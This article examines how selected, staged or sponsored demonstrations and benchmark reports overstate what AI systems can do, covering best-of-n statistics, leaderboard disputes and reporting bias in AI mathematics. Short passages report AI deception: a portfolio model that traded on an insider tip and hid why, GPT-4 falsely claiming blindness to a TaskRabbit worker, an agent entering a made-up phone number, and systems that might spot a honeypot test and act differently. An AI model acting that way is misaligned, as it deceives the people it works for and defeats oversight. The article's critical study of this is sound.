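# Sponsored and selectively shown demonstrations of AI capability and safety

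## What a demonstration of an AI system can and cannot show

A demonstration of an AI system shows an audience one or more of the system's outputs or actions as evidence of what the system does. Examples include launch videos, screenshots of a striking answer, live performances on a conference stage, and a safety researcher's transcript of a model misbehaving. The software industry relied on demonstrations long before current AI. Wagner and Capucciati (1996), in *Demo or Die*, described the demo they had designed at SunSoft as primarily a marketing tool, not a product.

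In a hypothetical example, a software company posts a two-minute video of its coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision. Someone types a request for an app that splits a restaurant bill among friends. The agent writes the code, tests it and opens the finished app, which works.

How much a viewer can conclude from one successful demonstration depends on facts the demonstration doesn't show. It also matters that an AI model, unlike most ordinary software, can produce a different result each time it gets the same request. Every demonstration therefore shows one of a very large number of possible outputs.

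### Why the same request gives different results

A coding agent is built around a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks the next token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> possible continuations of 20 tokens.

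A setting called temperature controls how random a model's output is. Anthropic's *Method*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, gives a default temperature of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1 and says that results will not be fully deterministic even at 0. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab on the main reason, which is that providers process requests in batches whose size varies with server load and slightly alters the calculation.

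Small differences between runs may only change the wording of a chatbot's answer, but an agent acts on its own output and continues from the result, so a small early difference can lead to a different design or outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this effect over 60,000 runs, in which coding agents built on three models attempted the same 500 software-repair tasks ten times per configuration. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. An agent using the model Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of tasks in a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 76.2% of tasks at least once, but only 49.1% all five times.

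Results vary less between runs when a system almost always succeeds. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the same job three times, and its success rate stayed near 96%. Even so, the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. One run gives a fairly accurate picture of a very dependable system, but a viewer who sees only that run cannot tell whether the system is dependable.

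### What the viewer does not know

An attempt is one run of a system on a task, whether or not anyone outside sees the result. The denominator is the total number of attempts from which the presenter chose the results to show. The selection rule is the rule, stated or not, that the presenter used to choose them.

The company in the invented case might have promised to publish its first attempt whatever happened, or it might have kept filming until an attempt worked. The two videos could be identical, yet they are very different evidence. Suppose an optimist thinks the agent succeeds 98% of the time and a pessimist thinks 2%. If the company had promised to publish its first attempt, a success favors the optimist by 49 to 1. If it would have kept filming all month, a success favors neither, because both expected to see one eventually.

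The number of attempts is only one of the things missing from the frame. The viewer also does not know:

- Why the company chose a bill-splitting app. It may have tried twenty kinds of app and kept the one that went well. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks whether a chess program is "good at chess" if it beats a world champion and loses to an amateur. A film of the champion's defeat would hardly raise the question.
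- What the full prompt contained. The line typed on screen may follow pages of instructions that engineers refined over weeks. Small changes to the input can matter a good deal: according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), accuracy on mathematics problems can fall significantly when someone inserts irrelevant information.
- What the editor removed, such as waiting time, error messages or a crash.
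- Whether a person helped, and at which step.
- What the run cost in computing and staff time.
- Who paid for the video, or gave the presenter money, access or gifts.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a real experiment much like the invented one and reports most of these facts. The researchers asked an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They had first made two dry runs that stopped short of submission, and they told the agent that it was being evaluated. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent could not find login credentials it already had. The experiment cost about $1,000,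 of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking Apple's review queue. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and the agent had entered a made-up phone number on Apple's form.

A two-minute cut of the same run could have shown the request, the code and the App Store page, and viewers would have learned none of this.

### Existence claims and rate claims

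An existence claim is a claim that a system can do something at least once, while a rate claim is about how often it does something under stated conditions. "This agent can build a bill-splitting app" is an existence claim, and one genuine success proves it. "This agent builds a working app from a one-line request nine times in ten" is a rate claim, and the video provides little evidence for it. The two are easy to confuse because "can" is used for both. For example, saying that someone "can cook" implies that they have made more than one edible dinner.

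A claim about how often a system succeeds needs more support than a claim that it can succeed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sets three conditions for a valid claim about reliability: a clear definition of failure, specified operating conditions and documented evidence. For the bill-splitting app, someone would have to decide whether an app that loses a cent in rounding counts as working. They would also have to specify the range of requests, the version of the agent and the budget per attempt, and keep a record of every run.

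Burden defines a task as a family of instances, together with a probability distribution over which instances come up. If R(π, μ) is the possibly random result of system π on instance μ, then the system's performance on that instance is the expected value ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]. For a pass-or-fail task, this is the success rate over repeated trials. How well the agent builds apps in general is therefore an average over both repeated attempts at each request and the requests that customers actually make, but the video shows one attempt at one request.

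An average success rate, even a correct one, doesn't show whether an agent's results on each task are consistent. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average as one that succeeds half the time on every task, but only the first lets its user learn which tasks to trust it with. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this consistency with a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten. They combined this score with other measures of reliability, tested 15 models on two benchmarks, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A more impressive demonstration than last year's is therefore weak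 evidence that everyday failures have become rare.

Failed attempts can't prove that an AI system lacks a capability. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that no search can conclusively refute a statement like "unicorns exist", because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry explains, a unicorn missing from one place might still turn up in another. Similarly, forty failures make the claim "this agent can build the app" less likely to be true but don't rule it out, because a better prompt or better tools might bring success on the next try. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on what a system can do but never an upper bound. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws in a security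 test. When other researchers connected the same model to better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

### Selecting, staging and paying

A demonstration can mislead its audience without any false statement if the presenter selects among real outputs, stages what the audience sees of a run, or is paid to show it.

Selection can mislead viewers even when every output is real. Suppose a company made forty attempts, three produced a working app, and it posted the best-looking one with the caption "Our agent built this app from a single prompt". The caption is true, and the post shows that the agent can build such an app. But viewers will infer too high a success rate, and the error grows in a calculable way with the number of attempts behind the one shown. Showing only the best of n attempts is called best-of-n. A company can also select among model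 variants or whole tests in this way.

Staging changes what the audience sees of a run, for example through editing, speeding up or hidden human help. In the invented case, the company could cut a three-hour run to two minutes and not mention that an engineer restarted a stalled process off camera, even though every frame shown is genuine. Staging can also undermine the existence claim. If the engineer also fixed the bug that kept the app from opening, the agent may never have built a working app. Some entire products have relied on hidden human work. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites ScaleFactor, a startup that advertised AI bookkeeping while, according to former employees, dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand. ScaleFactor made untrue claims, but the company in the invented case could mislead viewers just by leaving out the engineer's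 help.

A sponsored demonstration can mislead viewers even if the payment doesn't affect the run itself. Suppose a company gives a popular programmer a fee and early access to its agent, and the programmer tries it on camera, likes it and says so. The attempt may be typical, the footage uncut and the praise sincere. Viewers still assume the programmer has nothing at stake, and they do not see the programmers whom the company passed over as too critical. The company is the sponsor, which here means anyone who pays for a demonstration or gives money, access or gifts to the person who shows it. US advertising rules call such a tie a material connection if it could affect how much weight the audience gives the endorsement.

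Raji and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission, the country's main consumer protection agency, can act against a seller who makes no false statement but implies a misleading claim, and it need not show that the seller intended to deceive.

### Capable, safe or dangerous

A video of an agent finishing a bill-splitting app is meant to show that the agent is capable. A second video might show the agent stopping to ask for confirmation when told to delete a customer database, to suggest that it is safe. A third might show it deleting the database without being told to, to suggest that it is dangerous. Any of these videos could be selectively chosen, staged or paid for, but they do not support their messages equally well.

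One genuine demonstration can show that an AI system has a capability, but it cannot show that the system is safe. A safe system does harm never, or very rarely, even in conditions nobody has tried, and the video of the agent asking for confirmation shows only that it asked once. In Popper's best-known example, no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. Barnett and Thiergart apply similar reasoning to "honeypots", tests that offer an AI system an apparent chance to cause harm unobserved. A honeypot can expose bad behavior but cannot give robust evidence of good behavior, since a sophisticated system might recognize the test and act differently elsewhere.

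A single demonstration can show that a dangerous behavior is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. If an agent deletes a database unprompted even once, a company about to give it access to customer data has reason to care. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, separates capability from propensity, the tendency to attempt something. It cites a study in which a model managing a stock portfolio sometimes traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. The researchers who ran that study called their single scenario an "existence proof" and declined to say how likely the behavior was in practice.

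Retellings tend to leave out such caveats, along with any human help. In a widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The lie is still worth knowing about, but the model did not devise and carry out the whole scheme alone.

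### Why demonstrations are still useful

A legislator with two minutes to spare can watch an AI system build an app and understand what happened, but will not read 60,000 run logs. One genuine success is also enough to show that a system can do a task at all.

A demonstration can prove that a capability exists only if it is genuine. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers who taught sign language to apes collected remarkable anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. Summerfield and colleagues recount that the psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. This full record showed that the anecdotes did not prove apes could use language, as they had seemed to.

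Demonstrations also give early warning. Kapoor and colleagues grant that a one-off success may be a poor guide to a typical attempt, but argue that what an agent can do today under favorable conditions may soon be common. Large experiments are also too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, in an experiment that cost about $20,000. The researchers told Apple about their app four weeks before they published, because agents might soon submit apps in bulk. A single success was nearly enough to justify that warning, since a spammer who can build and submit an app for $25 can tolerate many failures. A business that wants an agent to run its payroll needs to know how often it will fail.

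## How much choosing the best result exaggerates

A system that rarely succeeds will still produce a success worth filming if its maker keeps trying. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that no attempt affects another. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and all of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

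1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

An agent that builds a working app only 5% of the time has about an 8% chance (0.95<sup>50</sup>) of failing fifty times in a row. A company that makes fifty attempts therefore has about a 92% chance of getting at least one video of it working. After fourteen attempts, the chance is better than even. Retrying can also be cheap. Building the breathing-exercise app and submitting it to Apple's store cost $25, so fifty such runs would cost $1,250.

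### What a viewer should believe

A viewer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the evidence should change their mind. They multiply their starting odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose a viewer thinks an agent is equally likely to be good, succeeding 90% of the time, or poor, succeeding 5% of the time. The company makes one attempt, which it would show whatever the result, and the agent succeeds. A good agent is 18 times as likely as a poor one to succeed (0.90 / 0.05), so the viewer should now be about 95% confident that the agent is good.

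Now suppose the company made fifty attempts and picked a success. A good agent was almost certain to produce at least one, but a poor agent also had a 92% chance. The likelihood ratio is only 1.08, so the viewer's confidence that the agent is good should rise from 50% to 52%.

| Attempts (n) | Chance that a poor agent (5%) succeeds at least once | Confidence that the agent is good, after one chosen success | Expected best of n scores, in standard deviations above the average |
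|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 82% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 40% | 71% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 64% | 61% | 1.87 |
| 50 | 92% | 52% | 2.25 |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 2.51 |

Viewers seldom know n, the number of attempts. Suppose this viewer thinks it equally likely that the company showed its only attempt and that it picked the best of fifty. The viewer then expects a successful video 95% of the time from a good agent and 49% of the time from a poor one, so seeing a success leaves the viewer 66% confident that the agent is good. If the company really did film its only attempt, the video would justify 95% confidence, but the viewer stays at 66% because the company can't prove how it chose the video.

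Announcing the number of attempts would correct the viewer's mistake but add little information about the agent. To show how well the agent performs, the company must also give the number of successes. A viewer who learns that three of fifty attempts worked can be practically certain that the agent is the poor one, although estimates of the success rate are more precise with more attempts. The same arithmetic applies when a company announces that its system has solved a famous mathematics problem and doesn't mention its failures on other problems.

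### One attempt or several: pass@1 and pass@k

AI developers often publish success rates as pass@k, the share of tasks a system solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the share it solves in a single attempt. If a system succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the chance that a random k of those runs include at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes in ten runs, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 92%.

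Putting a system's average success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> can greatly overstate how many tasks it will solve at least once in n attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues tested a Devstral-2 agent whose average success rate was 63.5%. If it had had that chance of success on every task, it would have solved 99% of them at least once in five attempts and 10% of them all five times. It actually solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% all five times. The agent could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and retrying helps only with the tasks in between. A company that wanted a flattering video of this agent would gain more from choosing a task it does reliably than from retrying a hard one.

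Pass@k is a fair measure for users who can make k attempts and easily recognize a good result, which may include a programmer whose software has thorough automatic tests. For someone who asks for a legal contract and can't judge the answer, pass@1 is the relevant number. Comparing one agent's pass@k with another's pass@1 is misleading. A company that compared its own five-attempt score with a rival's one-attempt score could show a lead of almost 13 points even if both used the same Devstral-2 agent.

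### Choosing among noisy scores

Most published results are scores rather than single successes, and picking the highest of several scores exaggerates in a similar way. Every test score contains some random error, from the choice of questions, the randomness of the model's output or the opinions of the judges. Suppose a company has ten equally good versions of a model, and each version's score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations, or 3 points, too high on average. With a hundred versions, the highest will be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 5 points, too high. On a fresh test, the winner would tend to score about the same as the others.

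Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the bidder who wins an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the idea to rankings of language models. Among models with the same true performance, those near the top of a ranking tend to have inflated scores and those near the bottom deflated ones. This happens even when every result is published, because readers select the best results themselves when they look at the top of the ranking. Keeping the test questions private doesn't remove the bias, which comes from sampling error and not from models having seen the questions. In one example, the paper's correction lowers a score by 0.9 percentage points, to 78.3%, a change that matters only when competing models are about a point apart.

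Versions of a model usually differ in quality as well as luck, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true quality of a company's versions and the test's error are both normally distributed, with standard deviations σ<sub>true</sub> and σ<sub>noise</sub>. The best observed score then beats the average version by m<sub>n</sub> × √(σ<sub>true</sub>² + σ<sub>noise</sub>²), where m<sub>n</sub> is the figure in the last column of the table. A share σ<sub>true</sub>² / (σ<sub>true</sub>² + σ<sub>noise</sub>²) of that lead is quality that users will get if the company releases the winning version, and the rest is luck. Much of the best-known dispute about selection in AI testing is about how large these two parts are.

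### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, formerly LMArena and now Arena, converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates players' strengths from their game results. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model rated 17 points above should win about 52%. By 2025 companies were citing their Arena rank in launch announcements, and journalists were following the rankings closely.

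In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused the site of letting a few companies test many private variants of a model and publish only the best result. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. The rest came from Stanford, Princeton and other institutions.

To count the private variants, the researchers collected 5,864 head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. On the main leaderboard they found 27 variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but only one each from xAI, Reka, Alibaba and StepFun. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. OpenAI had three across both. They found none from academic labs and could not identify the makers of 14 other models. They acknowledge that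 a model can misreport its maker and that the period favored a high count for Meta, which was about to launch its Llama 4 models.

Singh and colleagues also point to how quickly the top position changed hands. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and Google regained first place with another model a day later. They think Google could hardly have managed this without testing several variants in parallel. The timing is some evidence for that, but it doesn't show how many variants Google tried.

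Singh and colleagues simulated model variants by drawing their ratings from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, then recorded the highest. Testing 10 variants raised the best rating by about 100 points. An appendix gives a smaller effect, about 50 points from 20 variants. The two results differ because they assume different spreads. Based on the expected maxima in the table, the larger effect requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the smaller one about 27. The researchers chose these spreads rather than measuring them. They also described the simulated ratings as the variants' true ratings, so the winning variant among the 10 really is about 100 points better than the average one.

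In a second simulation, a company with a weaker family of models overtook a company with a stronger family when only the first company could test several variants and publish the best one.

In March 2025 the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each a serious candidate for release. The highest and lowest scores were 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The difference between the identical copies was due to luck alone. The 38-point gap between the larger models reflects both luck and real differences, and a single gap is not enough evidence to tell how much each contributed.

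Private testing also gives companies a supply of users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI received 20.4%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, received 29.7%. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was slightly lower (65.9%, compared with 66.5%). So a variant can become truly better at pleasing Arena's voters without becoming more knowledgeable.

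The paper also reports that single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons on their busiest days, while Reka's peak was 3.3%. These figures are themselves best-of-n results, since each is the highest of many daily estimates, some based on only about 100 comparisons. They are probably a few percentage points too high, but the gap between the companies is far too wide for chance to explain.

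The researchers found that 205 of the site's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site listed only 47 as retired. They showed in simulations that removing models while users' prompts are changing can change the ranking of those that remain.

### Arena's reply and its later rules

In its published reply, Arena objected that the 100-point figure depended on an arbitrary variance and had nothing to do with the site's data. It calculated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this effect shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

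The two sides disagree less about the effect of luck than their dispute suggests. According to Singh and colleagues, a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of 6.3 points. They calculate that the best of 50 identical variants would gain 17.7 points, but their formula is an approximation that overestimates the gain, which is about 14 points when calculated exactly. Luck therefore adds roughly 10 to 20 points to the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes, enough to pass a few close rivals but far less than 100.

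Real differences between variants can add much more. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the winner should lead the average variant by about 47 points, 43 from real quality and 4 from luck. Arena is therefore right that most of a large gain reflects a model its voters prefer. But as Singh and colleagues point out, a company with one entry can't search for its best variant this way, and outsiders can't tell how much of a company's high rank came from choosing among variants.

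Arena also dismissed the experiment with identical copies because the two scores had overlapping margins of error: 1069 give or take 27, and 1054 (Arena's own figure for the lower score) give or take about 20. The difference was ordinary noise, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes the best of several scores. If these are 95% margins, the standard error was about 12 points, and the best of ten identical copies would score about 18 points too high on average.

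On access, Arena replied that its rules on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It also promised to state in future that all companies may test several variants, which suggests that its earlier wording was unclear. The two sides disagreed about the share of open models partly because they counted differently. Arena's figure of 40.9% included models such as Llama, which anyone can download but which come with license restrictions. Singh and colleagues reported those models separately from fully open-source ones, and their two categories add up to 38.6%. Arena's complaint about the training experiment was fairer, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so a doubled win rate there does not establish a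 similar gain among human voters.

Arena kept several of its promises. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a 2025 version of the rules that Arena has since replaced, stated explicitly that all companies could test several variants. It introduced a public list of retired models from June 15, 2025, and in it Arena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1. However, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, still lets companies test unreleased variants under anonymous labels, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. It sets no limit on the number of variants and does not require anyone to publish that number. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

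Both versions mark a model's score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck, but how quickly depends on whether Arena keeps the old ones. If it does, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones still leaves about three-fifths of the original bias. New votes also don't show how many variants a company tried. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap private testing at, for example, three variants at a time, but the current rules require neither.

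### Llama 4: one name, several models

A company can also submit a different model from the one it releases, so that users don't get even the real part of the gain. Meta did this when it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. Willison quotes LMArena's statement that the high-ranking entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version customized to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons and said it would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and tighten its rules. For models that companies preview on the site before launch, Arena now requires written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical, and it removes a model from the leaderboard if they differ.

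The substitution extended beyond Chatbot Arena. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is one former insider's account, but it fits what LMArena had found independently.

Using a different model for each test produces a set of scores that no single model achieved. Suppose one variant scores 80% on a coding test and 60% on a conversation test, while another scores 65% and 78%. A launch table might list 80% and 78% under one name, although neither variant achieved both. Each score may be accurate and repeatable, so finding the problem requires checking which variant produced it rather than rerunning the same tests on the same variants.

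### Choosing which tests to report

Even with a single model and honest scores, a company can choose which benchmarks to publish. Suppose two models are equally good, so each has an even chance of leading on any given benchmark, and results on different benchmarks are independent. If one company runs twenty benchmarks, it has a 99.4% chance of finding five to report on which its own model leads.

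*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a public collection of datasets for testing methods that classify sequences of measurements. The collection's maintainers noticed that many papers reported results on only some of the datasets without giving a reason. To show the problem with this, they made an idea they knew to be worthless look very good by reporting only twenty datasets on which it beat the standard method. They could not tell whether the researchers behind the other papers had done the same, because an outsider can't know whether a researcher picked the datasets before or after seeing the results.

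*Position* (2026), a paper on claims to be "state of the art", cites a 2025 study by Roque and colleagues in which the choice of datasets alone could make a large fraction of methods look best. The paper accepts that average scores help engineers find good models, but argues that they don't justify a general claim of superiority. For instance, a model with a high average across MMLU's 57 subjects may still be weak in chemistry.

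In practice the results of different benchmarks are not independent, and the more closely two tests agree, the less a company gains by choosing between them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as well as rankings on tests of the same capability. But rankings on two safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly, even when both were supposed to measure the same thing. A company therefore has more room to pick favorable results when it reports on safety than when it reports on capability.

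In bias testing, for example, Desai and colleagues found that recent commercial releases often report only one benchmark, the accuracy score from a test called BBQ. Models' rankings on that score were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. A company that improves its model's reasoning may therefore appear to have made it less biased. The company may not intend this, since reporting the BBQ score may simply have become customary.

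### Who paid for the test: FrontierMath

A company can influence a benchmark before anyone runs it. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. OpenAI used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation, and the two organizations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the o3 release. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train the model on the benchmark.

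Training on the test problems would have made the o3 score nearly meaningless, because a model can memorize answers. The secret funding does not show that OpenAI did this. Branford and Kraft go further than the evidence when they write that such behavior "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The score may have been accurate, but someone who read it at the launch had no reason to ask what access OpenAI had or what stopped it from training on the problems. A viewer who knew about the funding would have wanted a written agreement, or problems that OpenAI had never seen.

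### How release reports choose benchmarks in 2026

Companies now choose from a long and changing list of tests. *SLR-Eval* (2026) counts 26 software engineering benchmarks across 39 major model releases between October 2025 and October 2026. Some turnover is reasonable, because a test can no longer distinguish the leading models once they all score close to 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real software problems, the top score rose from 4.4% in the benchmark's early days to 79.2% by December 2025 and 97% by September 2026.

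The same reason may explain a gap that Agarwal and Jain (2026) describe in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. In August 2026, they found no reported scores for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, although both tests were once standard. The Indian company Sarvam AI did report scores for its largest model, which were 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500. On newer tests, the leading developers published more results and the Indian developers published fewer. No Indian model had a score on either of two recent versions of ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles.

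Not every developer reports only the tests that suit it. Sarvam also published a poor result, a score of 11.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7. Agarwal and Jain note that when a score is missing, the developer may not have run the test, may have run it and kept the result private, may have left it out for strategic reasons, or may have thought it irrelevant. The public record doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

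Release reports do share some benchmarks, which limits how freely a company can choose which to report. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) drew on benchmarks commonly used across the 2026 reports for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7, and added others from academic papers. They had an AI agent inspect more than 34,000 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found major flaws, such as wrong answers or missing instructions, in 25.7% of all tasks and 42.2% of safety tasks.

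Removing the flawed tasks raised models' average results by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at the command line, and it changed the order of the models. The agent's judgments are imperfect. On Terminal-Bench 2, 58% of its findings closely matched problems that the benchmark's maintainers had identified independently, though the maintainers' list was incomplete. Even so, two companies that both report "SWE-bench Verified" results could rank models differently because they made different, defensible decisions about which tasks to exclude. A company that chooses the exclusions after seeing its results has another way to pick the best score.

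When the whole industry leaves out the same thing, comparing companies' reports won't reveal it. *SLR-Eval* found that 24 of 26 software engineering benchmarks give the agent a specification, assume that it is correct and complete, and grade only whether the code meets it. None tests whether an agent can design a sound specification. The paper tests this skill with 58 design proposals for projects such as Linux and Kubernetes, grading agents on whether they find and fix the problems that human experts raised. The best of 23 agents scored 0.447 out of 1.

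## Successes announced without their failures: AI in mathematics

AI systems have now solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it and confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

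One proof is enough to establish an existence claim, however many other problems Claude failed to solve. But the failures still matter to anyone who wants to know how often AI solves such problems, what a solution costs and how much of the work people do. By Alpöge's account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem and then steered the search toward a setting where he might combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Someone who read only the headline of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) would credit the AI alone.

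Mathematicians noticed early in 2026 that they were hearing about AI's successes and not its failures, and several groups have since tried to count both.

### Tao on reporting bias

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions that are still open, and many people have tried to solve them with AI. In January 2026 Neel Somani solved Erdős problem 281 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, called the solution "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. But Tao warned that the public was getting a skewed picture, because people rarely publish failures while successes go viral.

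Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven had just built a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems. The attempts succeeded 1 to 2% of the time, mostly on the easier problems. Models have improved a great deal since then, but even at that rate, people who try 600 problems should expect six to twelve solutions to announce.

Tao returned to the subject in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, where he observed that most such evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set out the four shortcomings he identified:

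- People announce successes and not failures. Unless they also disclose which problems they tried, nobody can calculate a success rate.
- They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used, so the cost of a result is unknown.
- They don't make clear how far human mathematicians guided the system. The users are probably skilled, and their unpublished prompts may have steered the search.
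- It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the mathematical literature, and so in the model's training data.

Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, add a fifth. Nobody systematically gives different models the same problems, so outsiders can't tell which model is better or when models could first solve a given problem.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced what it called "a selection of ten results", in a passage quoted on the website Human Progress. All ten were real advances on long-standing problems, but the passage does not give the number of problems attempted.

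Adamczewski and Bloom also cite an earlier project that did report how many statements it attempted. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems in a public Lean library, and it resolved nine of them, or 2.5%. Those nine statements came from seven problems, because the library split some problems into parts and included variants. The agent unambiguously resolved only four of the seven.

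### FrontierMath Erdős: a fixed list of problems

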